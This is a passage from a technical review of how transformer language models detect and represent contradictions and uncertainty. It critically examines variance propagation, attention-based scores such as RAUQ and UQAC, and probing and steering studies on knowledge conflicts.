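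Several heads can also preserve the disagreement by attending to different tokens. If one head gives the opening line a weight of 0.9 and another gives the small print 0.9, their outputs are 0.8 and −0.8. Both heads add to the residual stream, so the outputs cancel if they write in the same direction. If they write in different directions, a feed-forward block can compare the two outputs, x and y, using ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) equals the distance between x and y, which is 1.6 for the contradictory leaflet and zero for one whose statements agree.

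Lowering the confidence of the answer takes a further, nonlinear step. If a later layer only adds a multiple of the conflict signal to the logit difference, it pushes every contradictory leaflet towards the same answer, making some Yes answers less confident and some No answers more confident. To reduce confidence in both, the network has to shrink the difference towards zero, using normalisation or another feed-forward block, for example. The arithmetic shows that a transformer can do all this, but experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model does, and later layers may damp the signal before it has any effect.

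### Giving every number a variance

An ordinary transformer computes a single value for each entry in a hidden state. Bayesian deep learning treats the trained weights as probability distributions, which makes it possible to compute a variance for each entry as well. The straightforward method is to draw many sets of weights, run the network with each, and see how much the outputs vary. Variance propagation replaces these runs with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance through every layer. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to transformers including GPT-2, and *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) revised several of the rules for propagating variance.

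A linear layer computes y = Σ w(i)·x(i) + b. If the weights, the inputs and the constant b are all independent, the mean of y comes from putting in the means, and its variance is:

var(y) = Σ [(var(w) + mean(w)²)·var(x) + var(w)·mean(x)²] + var(b)

A weight with mean 2 and variance 0.1, applied to an input with mean 3 and variance 0.5, gives an output with mean 6 and variance 4.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.95. About 2 of this variance comes from the uncertain input, and 0.9 is what the uncertain weight would produce if the input were exactly 3.

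The simplest rule for carrying variance through a nonlinear function is to multiply it by the square of the function's slope at the mean input. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so this rule gives zero output variance whenever the mean input is negative, even if the input could easily have been positive. Wieczorek and colleagues avoid this by computing the exact mean and variance of the output for a normally distributed input.

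The rule for residual addition adds the variance of the block's output to the variance of the vector the block read. This assumes that the two are independent, although the block computed its output from that vector. If a block reads x and outputs −0.5x, the sum is 0.5x, which has a quarter of the variance of x, but the rule gives 1.25 times the variance of x.

Normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its own numbers, which is itself uncertain. Li and colleagues compute the spread from the means alone. Wieczorek and colleagues use its expected square:

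E[s²] = s²(means) + (1 − 1/D)·(average variance)

Here D is the number of entries in the vector. Suppose the means have a squared spread of 1 and the average variance is 3. In a wide layer the expected squared spread is then about 4, so the rule divides the means by 2 instead of 1. An uncertain vector therefore comes out smaller, which can reduce the margin at the output.

### Fixed and uncertain attention weights

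For attention, both papers compute the attention weights from the means and then treat them as exact. Only the values are uncertain:

mean(y) = Σ a(i)·mean(v(i))

var(y) = Σ a(i)²·var(v(i))

Li and colleagues chose this because a normal distribution is no longer close to normal after a softmax. The scores are also hard to handle before the softmax, because each score is a product of a query and a key that both depend on the uncertain input.

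This rule doesn't account for the contradiction in the museum leaflet. If both values have a variance of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, the output has a variance of 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05. The variance is the same whether the means are +1 and −1 or +1 and +1, because the formula doesn't include the means.

If the attention weights were treated as uncertain, the output variance would depend on how far apart the values are. With two tokens, the output is a·v(1) + (1 − a)·v(2), so uncertainty about a adds (v(1) − v(2))²·var(a) to the variance. If a has a standard deviation of 0.1, this term is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 for two contradictory tokens whose values differ by 2, and zero for two agreeing tokens. The method treats the weights as fixed, so it omits this term, the only one that depends on the difference between the values. Even this term would not reliably detect contradictions, because it is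 zero whenever there is no uncertainty about a.

Uncertain weights also make variance compound from layer to layer. When the weights are fixed, an uncertain hidden state affects the head's output only through the values, and doubling its variance doubles the variance it passes on. When they are not, the same hidden state also makes queries and keys uncertain. For one independent query number q and key number k, the variance of their product is:

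var(q·k) = mean(q)²·var(k) + mean(k)²·var(q) + var(q)·var(k)

If both variances double, the last term quadruples. The uncertain score gives an uncertain weight, which multiplies an uncertain value, and the result enters the next layer's queries, keys and values. The softmax limits this growth, since a weight between 0 and 1 can have a variance of at most 0.25. Holding the weights fixed avoids the feedback but doesn't make the estimate accurate in a deep network. Wieczorek and colleagues note that each rule's errors accumulate with depth, mainly because the rules ignore correlations and assume normal distributions. They correct for this by fitting factors that scale the variance at several layers.

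### What the variance methods have achieved

Wieczorek and colleagues compared the methods by coverage, the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate at or below 0.5%. These are their results for two transformers that answer questions about images and one that classifies images.

| Task and model | Mean weights only | Li and colleagues' rules | Wieczorek and colleagues' rules | Four sampled runs |
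|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about image pairs (NLVR2, BEiT-3) | 8.5% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 14.0% |
| Questions about images (VQAv2, ViLT) | 2.4% | 2.6% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100, ViT-Base) | 39.2% | 36.7% | 45.1% | 44.9% |

The figures for NLVR2 have standard errors of more than two percentage points, but the overall pattern is clear. Under the older rules, the means stay identical to those of the ordinary network until the last layer, and one scaling factor then adjusts all the variances. This can improve calibration, but it hardly changes which answers rank as most certain. The newer rules let the variance alter the means at every normalisation and nonlinear function, so uncertainty in an early layer can change the final answer. Because the improved model's computation differs from the original transformer's, the gain does not show that an unmodified model uses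 its own uncertainty. The tests covered image and image-and-text models that choose an answer from a list. Text generation remains future work.

By contrast, a method called GAPA leaves the model's predictions unchanged. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) keep the trained weights fixed and assign uncertainty to the outputs of nonlinear functions. They first record the inputs to these functions on a reference set of texts. When a new text produces inputs further from the recorded ones, the variance is larger. Later layers carry this variance to the logits, where the researchers draw 512 samples for each prediction. Their score is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the samples. It is high when the samples give high probability to different tokens and zero when the samples are identical.

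They recorded LLaMA-3.2-3B's activations on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested whether the score could separate other Wikipedia text from general web pages. With about a thousand or more stored reference points, the score did better than the entropy of the ordinary output, even after they rescaled the logits by the factor that worked best on the test data. This is evidence that hidden activations can help identify unfamiliar text when output entropy is less informative. As Bergna and colleagues point out, the model had probably seen both kinds of text in training, so "unfamiliar" means different from the recorded set.

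These variances describe how the answer would change with other plausible weights, or how far the activations lie from recorded ones. They don't measure contradiction in the text, so a leaflet that contradicts itself in ordinary words can score low on both. Some contradictions might raise the variance across weights, if different plausible weights made the network rely on different statements, but testing that would require matched contradictory and consistent documents.

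### Dropout noise in the attention scores

*UAT-LITE* (Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to change the attention weights. It runs the trained model several times on the same input with dropout on, which randomly sets some of the network's numbers to zero and is normally active only during training. A token's uncertainty is the average standard deviation, across the runs, of the numbers in its initial vector. The method then multiplies the attention score between tokens i and j by exp(−λ·u), where λ sets the strength and u is the uncertainty of token i, token j or both.

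In Hossain and colleagues' default version, u is the uncertainty of token i, the attending token, so all of its scores shrink by the same factor and its attention spreads out. For example, halving scores of 2 and 0 changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. This differs from their description of the formula as reducing the influence of unstable tokens. In the version that uses the uncertainty of the token being attended to, the effect depends on the sign of the score. If one token has a score of −2 and another has a score of 0, halving the −2 raises the first token's weight from 0.12 to 0.27.

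The researchers tested classifiers from the BERT family, which read a whole text at once and do not generate text. Across three tasks, the average expected calibration error fell from 0.107 to 0.096, a reduction of 10%. The abstract gives an average relative reduction of about 20%, perhaps because it averages the percentages for each task. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, achieved a lower calibration error on familiar data with almost no extra computation. One of the tasks, MNLI, involves contradictions, since the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. But "contradiction" is a correct label there, so a good model should be confident when it finds one.

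The study also uses the law of total variance to divide the prediction's variance among the layers. Under this law, the variance of an output Y equals the average variance of Y once a quantity X is known, plus the variance of Y's average across the values of X. If X is the state after the first layer, the second term is that layer's share and the first term is the share of everything after it. Repeating the step gives each layer a share. Hossain and colleagues describe the shares as approximate and diagnostic, not as causal attributions. They depend on where the method adds noise, and the researchers chose the dropout rates themselves, using 0.1 for the initial vectors, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for feed-forward blocks. A large share for one layer therefore illustrates how dropout noise builds up, not where the model represents uncertainty about its input.

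### RAUQ: passing confidence from token to token

Unmodified attention weights may contain information about uncertainty. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger, but the model's answer included a falcon. One head in layer 29 gave the preceding token a relatively high weight throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Across questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, heads like this one attended more to the preceding token in correct answers than in wrong ones. Averaging over all heads in a layer largely hid the difference.

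Their method, RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), turns this into a score in three steps. In each layer it selects the head with the highest average attention from each answer token to the one before it. It then computes a confidence c(i) for each token. The first token's confidence is its probability, and every later token mixes its own probability P(i) with the confidence of the token before it:

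c(i) = α·P(i) + (1 − α)·a(i)·c(i−1)

Here a(i) is the selected head's attention from token i to token i−1, and α is 0.2 for base models, which have had no instruction training. The method averages −log c(i) over the answer to get each layer's uncertainty, then uses the highest value from the middle third of the layers as the score. For Llama-3.1-8B these are roughly layers 10 to 22, so the layer in the falcon example doesn't count towards the score.

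An answer of two tokens shows what the recurrence does. The table uses α = 0.2 and a single layer.

| P(1) | P(2) | Attention to first token | c(2) | Uncertainty from probabilities alone | RAUQ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.756 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.324 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.372 | 0.65 | 1.10 |

In the first row, c(2) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.756. The second row has the same probabilities, but weaker attention more than triples the uncertainty. In the third row, the model gave its first token a low probability and then gave a continuation of it a high one. The recurrence carries the first token's uncertainty forward, so the second token's confidence is only 0.372 even though its probability is 0.9.

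The formula passes confidence along outside the model. This doesn't show that the head carries confidence from one token to the next, or that the drop in attention affects the answer. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights with scores from another interpretability method, performance fell by only 0.4% on average, which suggests that the useful information isn't specific to attention.

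RAUQ was tested on twelve datasets for question answering, summarization and translation, none of them designed around contradictory input. The main metric was the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much answer quality improves when the system discards its most uncertain answers. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ranking. On Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413, compared with 0.069 for an earlier method that averages attention over all heads and includes the prompt. Restricting the earlier method to answer tokens raised its score to 0.101, and adding RAUQ's choice of heads raised it to 0.144. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from adding token probabilities and the recurrence. RAUQ beat the other methods on question answering and translation for all four main models, and on summarization for two. It added 0.3% to the running time, while methods that sample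 several answers added 400% or more.

For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, the researchers set α to 0.9 and replaced the token's probability with an entropy-based measure. The attention term then has a weight of only 0.1, so the score depends mainly on the output distribution. Most of the wrong answers that RAUQ rated as certain were common misconceptions, a type of error that matters for stored knowledge.

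### A test on passages that contradict themselves

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) applied RAUQ to the part of the FaithEval benchmark in which passages contradict themselves, so the questions have no valid answer. The paper also tested averaging attention over all prompt tokens instead of using only the preceding token. The AUROCs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct measure how well each score separated wrong answers from acceptable ones.

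| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.504 |
| Average entropy of the output | 0.510 |
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across sampled answers) | 0.469 |
| RAUQ, preceding token, selected head | 0.709 |
| RAUQ, preceding token, average of all heads | 0.696 |
| RAUQ, average over prompt tokens, selected head | 0.722 |

The output probabilities are no better than guessing, while the scores that include attention do much better. The way the best score is calculated suggests a simpler explanation for this gap than attention containing a sign of trouble that the output lacks.

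A head's attention weights sum to one. Their average over a prompt of 300 tokens therefore cannot exceed 1/300, or about 0.003, and the attention term in the recurrence almost disappears. For every token after the first, c(i) is then close to α·P(i). For an answer of N tokens, the score becomes:

uncertainty ≈ (average of −log P) + (1 − 1/N)·log(1/α)

The first part ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. The second depends only on the answer's length. It is zero for a one-token answer, half of log(1/α) for two tokens, and close to log(1/α) for a long answer. If Hajji and colleagues followed the original algorithm in setting the first token's confidence to its probability, the rise from 0.504 to 0.722 must come almost entirely from answer length. Longer answers count as less certain, which would work well if the model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its acceptable ones.

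The original RAUQ has the same tendency. If α is 0.2 and every token has an attention of 0.5 and a probability of 1, the uncertainty is 0 for a one-token answer, 0.26 for two tokens, and 0.44 for three. Hajji and colleagues did not use answer length as a baseline, which would have been the obvious check. They also chose α to maximize AUROC on their curated benchmarks, including this one, which gave the attention-based scores an advantage over scores with nothing to tune.

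Even without these problems, the test would not show that a score detects conflict, because all the passages in this part of the benchmark contradict themselves and there are no consistent ones to distinguish them from. The AUROC shows only whether the score can pick out bad answers to contradictory passages.

### Tracing an answer back through its reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a contradiction can disappear at an early step. Suppose a model is asked whether a museum is open on Mondays, and it writes "the museum is closed on Mondays" with probability 0.6 and "the museum is open on Mondays" with probability 0.4. It then answers No with probability 0.99 after the first sentence and 0.01 after the second. A user who sees only the first version sees a probability of 0.99 for No, but the probability over both versions is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598.

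The exact calculation would have to add up every possible line of reasoning. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) approximates it by finding the few tokens on which the answer seems to depend. Its method, UQAC, starts at the answer and follows the attention weights backwards. It ignores the weight on the prompt's opening marker, which often attracts attention regardless of content, and reduces the weights on the most recent tokens. It then selects the heads whose attention is most concentrated, takes the tokens they attend to most, and repeats the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning.

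The method keeps at most ten of these tokens, choosing those whose final-layer vectors are most similar to the answer's. It replaces them one at a time with any alternative whose probability is above 0.01, and adds up the probabilities of the original answer across the resulting versions. This produces about seven versions on average, including the original, and the model can evaluate them in parallel.

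In the museum example, this would lower the confidence from 0.99 if the chain included the word "closed" and the method tried "open" instead. But high attention doesn't prove that the answer depends on a token, and a search that changes one word at a time would miss a contradiction that requires two to change together. If the model writes "closed" with probability 0.995, the method doesn't try "open", even if the leaflet supports both equally. The tests used mathematics and logic problems with nine models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers report better calibration than other methods of similar computational cost, but these benchmarks test errors in reasoning and do not isolate contradictory input.

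### A consistency score for circuits

A more direct proposal is to measure whether the parts of a network agree with one another. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, defines such a score for a circuit, a group of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that researchers believe performs a particular task. The score has the form:

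EICS = E / (1 + C)

E estimates how much more information passes through the whole circuit than through its parts added together, as a share of the total. C measures inconsistency. For each connection from part u to part v, it uses a linear approximation to predict v's activation from u's and compares the prediction with v's actual activation. It then divides the combined error by the overall size of the activations. A high score is supposed to mean the circuit is working coherently.

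C can make a circuit that combines several inputs look inconsistent even when it works perfectly, because C compares the output with the prediction from each input alone. In the averaging head from the museum example, each token contributes half of its value to the output. If the values are +1 and −1, the predictions are 0.5 and −0.5 and the output is 0, so both errors have a size of 0.5. If both values are +1, both predictions are 0.5 and the output is 1, so the errors are the same size. C is lower for the agreement (0.35) than for the contradiction (0.50) only because the activations are larger.

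Krasnovsky tested the score only in a simulation of six connected nodes with random weights, not on a real language model. The score fell as noise increased. The simulation also made the two branches of the circuit less alike as the noise grew, which lowers E by design. Krasnovsky proposes, as future work, a test on factual questions that would compare ordinary prompts with ones likely to produce false answers.

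## A document against the model's memory: where the conflict appears in the layers

A leaflet that says the Louvre is in Lyon can be internally consistent and contradict only the model's stored knowledge. A conflict signal can therefore form only where the stored answer and the leaflet's answer are both present. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes on every layer to find where this happens.

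### One question, two passages

The researchers first asked a model each question without a document and took its reply as the stored answer. They then built two prompts per question, one with a passage that supports the stored answer and one with a passage that supports a different answer. Their main results come from NQSwap, a dataset that creates the conflict by replacing only the answer's name in the passage, so "The Louvre is in Paris" might become "The Louvre is in Lyon". The two prompts have almost the same length and vocabulary, so a probe can't easily use those features to tell them apart.

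Zhao and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each prompt as conflicting or consistent from the activations at its last token. Each layer has separate probes for the hidden state, the attention block's output and the feed-forward block's output. They trained every probe 20 times with different random seeds and kept the test questions out of the training set.

In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the probes' accuracy is at chance in the early layers. It starts to rise around layer 8, peaks at layer 13 or 14, and then falls slightly until the last layer. The best probe reaches 90% accuracy. Llama-2-7B shows the same trend on NQSwap and two other datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA.

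Chance accuracy in the early layers applies only to the last token. The word "Lyon" comes earlier in the prompt, and a mismatch could appear there several layers before attention carries it to the last token.

Zhao and colleagues trained a second set of probes, on conflicting prompts only, to predict whether the model will answer from the document or from memory. The probes' scores improve gradually from the first layer and peak at layer 16 or 17, two to four layers after those of the conflict probes. The researchers infer that the model settles on a source after detecting the conflict. But both sets of probes improve over many of the same layers, so the two processes may overlap, and a later peak doesn't show that one causes the other.

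From layer 20 to layer 30, the shape of the hidden state also depends on whether the model answers from the document or from memory. When it answers from the document, a few entries of the vector are much larger than the rest. For example, the vectors (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both have a length of 4, but the second has all of it in one entry. The hidden states likewise differed in shape but not significantly in length. This pattern indicates which source the model uses, but it cannot serve as a conflict signal, because Zhao and colleagues compared conflicting prompts only with each other.

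### A conflict signal or the coming answer?

A companion study, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), suggests that the conflict probe and the choice of source are hard to separate. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues repeated the probing on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the AUROC rises towards the middle layers and falls in later ones, especially for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

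They then steered the models towards using either the document or memory. Their method, SPARE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary (131,072 entries for the Llama models). The researchers picked the features whose activity is most informative about which source the model uses. To steer towards memory, SPARE subtracts the features associated with using the document and adds those associated with using memory, at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of conflicting NQSwap prompts on which the model's answer exactly matched the target.

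| Model | Stored answer, unsteered | Stored answer, steered to memory | Document's answer, unsteered | Document's answer, steered to document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |

SPARE has its largest effect in the middle layers, where the conflict is also easiest to detect. It has to add features as well as remove them. When the researchers only removed the features of the unwanted source, the scores for both the document's answer and the remembered answer fell to zero.

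When the conflict probes were applied again after steering Llama-3-8B at layer 15, steering towards memory had immediately made the conflict harder to detect, and steering towards the document had made it easier. The prompts hadn't changed, so they contradicted the model's stored knowledge as much as before.

One would expect this if the conflict probe partly detects the answer the model is about to give. On consistent prompts the model should nearly always give the stored answer, while on conflicting prompts the unsteered Llama-3-8B gives it only 26.6% of the time. A probe that ignored conflict and predicted "consistent" whenever the model was about to give the stored answer would be right on up to 100% of the consistent prompts and 73.4% of the conflicting ones, an accuracy of about 87%. The conflict probe's accuracy was not much higher, at 90%.

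The conflict probe peaks at layer 13 or 14, before the choice of source is most readable, which counts against this as the whole explanation. A direct check would compare conflicting prompts that the model answers from memory with consistent prompts that have the same answer. If a probe could still tell the two sets apart, it would be detecting more than the answer. Neither study reports this comparison.

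### Passages that disagree with each other

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that contradictions between passages also leave a detectable trace. They collected 5,781 items with six kinds of conflict and made a consistent version of each by removing evidence.

| Conflict | What differs between the pieces of evidence | Average number of pieces | What the consistent version keeps |
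|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Accurate and false findings | 2.66 | Accurate pieces |
| Inferential | Lines of reasoning with different conclusions | 5.66 | The original line of reasoning |
| Temporal | Facts that hold at different dates | 2.26 | Pieces that fit one date |
| Granularity | Broad and specific answers | 5.36 | One level of detail |
| Perspective | Opposing views | 4.48 | One view |
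| Ambiguity | People or things with the same name | 2.94 | One person or thing |

Several of these conflict types are not contradictions. One ambiguity item has a passage about a musician called Peter Cusack and another about a rugby league player of the same name, and both passages are true. The statements in a granularity conflict are compatible by definition, and each statement in a temporal conflict is true for its own date.

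Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the analysis on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. For most types of conflict, the AUROC exceeds 0.85 in the middle to late layers. Temporal and ambiguity conflicts plateau earliest, and inferential and misinformation conflicts emerge later. The AUROC for granularity conflicts falls and then rises again, while the AUROC for perspective conflicts peaks in the middle layers and then declines.

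The matched inputs differ in length, which weakens these results. The consistent versions contain less text, and Yang and colleagues report no control for this. Temporal items have 2.26 pieces of evidence on average, so keeping one date will often leave a single piece. A probe could score well by distinguishing one passage from two, and that information may be available in early layers, where the temporal and ambiguity scores level off. NQSwap avoids this problem because its two passages differ only in a name.

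Prompt length can't fully explain the results, however. Opposing opinions from Perspectrum, a set of short arguments for and against a claim, give a high AUROC at all layers. News articles from the website AllSides, which present an event from different political angles without contradicting each other outright, give scores near chance. Removing articles shortens those prompts too, so length alone should have helped the probe, although it is a noisier cue when articles vary in length. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models respond mainly to conflicts visible on the surface.

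They draw the same conclusion from two sets of logic problems. AUROC is consistently high on EntailmentBank, where the final claims clash directly. It is lower on FOLIO, where the clash appears only after several steps of reasoning, and it declines further in the last layers. But the way FOLIO's conflicts were created may limit its AUROC. GPT-5 was instructed to leave the premises unchanged half of the time, which makes the conflicting and consistent versions of those items identical, so no probe can separate them. If those items stayed in the probing data and made up half of the pairs, even a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 0.75, the average of 1 for the altered half and 0.5 for the rest.

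### Steering away from the first passage

Yang and colleagues also injected a vector into the hidden states, but they built it to correct a bias towards the first piece of evidence, not as a conflict vector. They found this bias in all seven models they tested. For each item in a calibration set, they ran the model once with all the evidence and once with each piece alone. They averaged the hidden states from the single-piece runs and subtracted the combined run's hidden state. They then averaged this difference over all items, scaled the resulting vector to a length of 1, and added it at every generated token. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer.

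| Conflict | Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | GPT-OSS-20B, unsteered | GPT-OSS-20B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | 24.8% | 37.0% | 35.7% | 45.7% |
| Misinformation | 27.5% | 35.4% | 51.8% | 56.0% |
| Temporal | 19.5% | 38.7% | 63.2% | 64.1% |

The gains for Llama are large, but it is less clear that they come from correcting the order bias. A different vector, which increases the model's general reliance on the supplied text without correcting for position, raised Llama's scores to 34.2%, 31.8% and 34.7%. These increases are between about half and four-fifths of the gain in each row.

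Adding the vector may also subtract part of the conflict signal. The vector is an average over items, and the first passage is about a different subject in each item, so most of its content cancels out. The remainder should include the difference between a prompt with one passage and a prompt with several conflicting passages. Yang and colleagues don't report how much the vector overlaps with their conflict probes, or how it changes the probability of the answers.

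### Conflict in the model's own reasoning

In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflict signals while models wrote out their reasoning about images. Some prompts showed images that contradict the models' stored knowledge, such as blue apples. Others paired a photograph with a misleading description. The rest asked a question from TruthfulQA and listed false answers to it, so the text contradicted stored knowledge.

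GPT-5 labeled about 7,500 responses from three models. It split each response into short claims and marked each claim as supported or as showing one of the three conflicts. Humans checked a 10% sample, with an agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect.

These labels mostly mark errors. If a model writes that the apples in the picture are red, the claim counts as a conflict because it contradicts the image. If the model correctly reports what the image shows despite a misleading description, the claim counts as supported, even though the prompt contains the same contradiction. The probe therefore separates wrong claims from right ones in responses to contradictory prompts. The study has no consistent prompts for comparison, so it doesn't measure a signal of conflict itself.

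In R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1, which each have 7 billion parameters and 28 layers, the AUROC exceeds 0.93 in layers 15 to 22 for two of the three conflicts (image against description, and text against stored knowledge). It then declines in the final layers. Llama-3.2V, which has 11 billion parameters and 40 layers, doesn't show this early decline, and its AUROC is still above 0.95 at layer 39.

The high scores partly depend on how Tang and colleagues set up the comparison. Each AUROC measures how well a probe separates one type of conflict from everything else, including text from the other two datasets. A probe can identify the TruthfulQA conflicts partly by recognising that the prompt lists false answers. This shortcut is less available when the task is to separate supported tokens from all conflicting ones, and a linear probe then scores between 0.82 and 0.89 on individual tokens. With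 a fixed decision rule, the probe misses 46.6% of the tokens in conflicting claims. Using the highest score within each claim improves the results, which suggests that the signal is concentrated in a few words.

Tang and colleagues also used the probe during generation. At each step, it scored the five most likely next tokens, and the model favoured those less likely to lead to a conflict. In R1-Onevision, this cut the share of conflicting tokens from 0.10 to 0.02 on prompts with misleading descriptions. The drop is less impressive because the same probe both guided the choice and measured the result. However, obvious errors, as judged separately by a language model, fell by about 30%, so the method did improve the content. Adding a vector that points from conflicting to supported tokens was less reliable, and it raised R1-Onevision's share of conflicting tokens from 0.15 to 0.20 on prompts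 with false answers.

### What a late decline in probe accuracy means

In most of these experiments, the conflict is easiest to detect before the last layer. The simplest explanation is that later blocks erase the signal. Zhao and colleagues found that probe accuracy in Llama-3-8B falls only slightly after layer 14, which seems to be evidence against complete erasure. But conflicting prompts usually lead to different answers from consistent ones, so a probe could stay well above chance by detecting the answer, even after any separate conflict signal had gone.

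The sharper fall in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks suggests that later blocks add little to the signal, but what earlier blocks added can remain in the residual stream.

A probe can also lose accuracy while the signal stays the same size. Suppose conflicting and consistent prompts differ by d on average along the probe's direction, and other content spreads each group around its average with a standard deviation of s. If both groups are normally distributed:

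AUROC = Φ(d / (s·√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2 and s = 1, the AUROC is 0.92. If later layers add unrelated content along the same direction and s rises to 2, the AUROC falls to 0.76, although d has not changed. None of the four studies reports d and s separately, so a lower AUROC in their results could come from a smaller signal or a larger spread.

The information might also have moved to another token. Attention copies information without deleting it, so a move can't explain the decline by itself, but it could let the information affect the output despite the decline. When the model writes the second token of its answer, attention in layer 15 uses the layer-14 hidden states of all earlier tokens. A conflict signal that peaks in layer 14 at the end of the prompt can therefore influence the second token even if it is gone by the last layer. This route can't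 affect the first token of the answer, so a signal at the last token of the prompt can change a one-word answer such as Yes or No only through the computation at that token. Zhao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues probed only the end of the prompt. Tang and colleagues probed the generated tokens, but they didn't trace a signal from one token to the next.

Later layers may instead encode the conflict in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Tang and colleagues trained a non-linear probe with three hidden layers and found little overall advantage over the linear one. They compared the two only at layer 20 of the smaller models and layer 39 of Llama-3.2V, where the signal was strongest, so the result doesn't show what happens in the layers where accuracy declines. On conflicts between text and stored knowledge, the non-linear probe scored 3 to 5 points lower than the linear one in all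 three models. A more flexible probe should be able to do at least as well, so training may not have found the best non-linear solution. The other studies used only linear probes.

Finally, the network may have turned the conflict into a choice of answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the choice of source becomes most readable after the conflict does, and their steering result shows that the two are linked inside the model. But these results don't establish that the choice replaces the conflict signal. If it did, a late layer should contain no difference between a conflicting and a consistent prompt with the same answer, which the studies didn't test.

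The four studies therefore don't rule out any of these explanations for where in the layers the decline occurs. But they show that the decline isn't universal, since Llama-3.2V keeps a strong signal almost to the last layer.

### The missing comparison with the output

None of the four studies compares the conflict signal with the entropy of the model's output on the same inputs. Zhao and colleagues report probe scores and the shape of the hidden states. In the steering study, Zhao and colleagues compute the probabilities of the stored answer and the document's answer, but use them only as weights when averaging features. Yang and colleagues measure accuracy and how evenly a response draws on its sources. Tang and colleagues report an entropy-based measure, but it measures the probe's certainty about its four labels, not the model's certainty about the next word.

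It is therefore still unknown whether the output probabilities reflect the conflict signal. In their medical experiment, Han and colleagues measured confidence under contradictory documents but did not examine the hidden states. Researchers could study both with the matched NQSwap prompts by recording, for each conflicting prompt, the probe's score at layer 14, the entropy at the output, and the margin between the stored answer and the document's answer. If the signal reaches the output, prompts with higher conflict scores should have higher entropy or a smaller margin, even among prompts on which the model gives the same kind of answer.

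## Contradictory premises and instructions: recognised but often not reported

A model can also signal a conflict by writing that two statements in the prompt cannot both be true. When it answers confidently without doing so, it may have missed the contradiction, or detected it and not mentioned it. A third possible failure is to mention the contradiction but still give the answer a probability close to 1.

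### Why a contradiction differs from a gap

If the museum's leaflet omits the opening hours, neither Yes nor No follows from it, but if it states both "open on Mondays" and "not open on Mondays", both follow. In classical logic, so does every other statement, a result known as the principle of explosion. For example, "the museum is open on Mondays" implies "the museum is open on Mondays or the moon is made of cheese", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. The leaflet also states that the museum is not open on Mondays, which rules out the first part, so the second must be true. The same steps prove any other statement, including that the moon is not made of cheese.

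Probability theory also gives no answer here. The probability of an answer A given evidence E is P(A and E) / P(E), which is undefined when E is a contradiction, because P(E) is then zero. To get a number, we have to treat the statements as reports that may be wrong. Suppose each line of the leaflet is right 90% of the time, independently of the other, and the museum was equally likely beforehand to be open or shut. The two lines then cancel out, and the probability of Yes is 0.5. If the small print is instead right 99% of the time, the probability of Yes drops to about 0.08. The leaflet doesn't give these reliabilities, so the most useful response is to point out the contradiction.

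### Inconsistent statements inside one model

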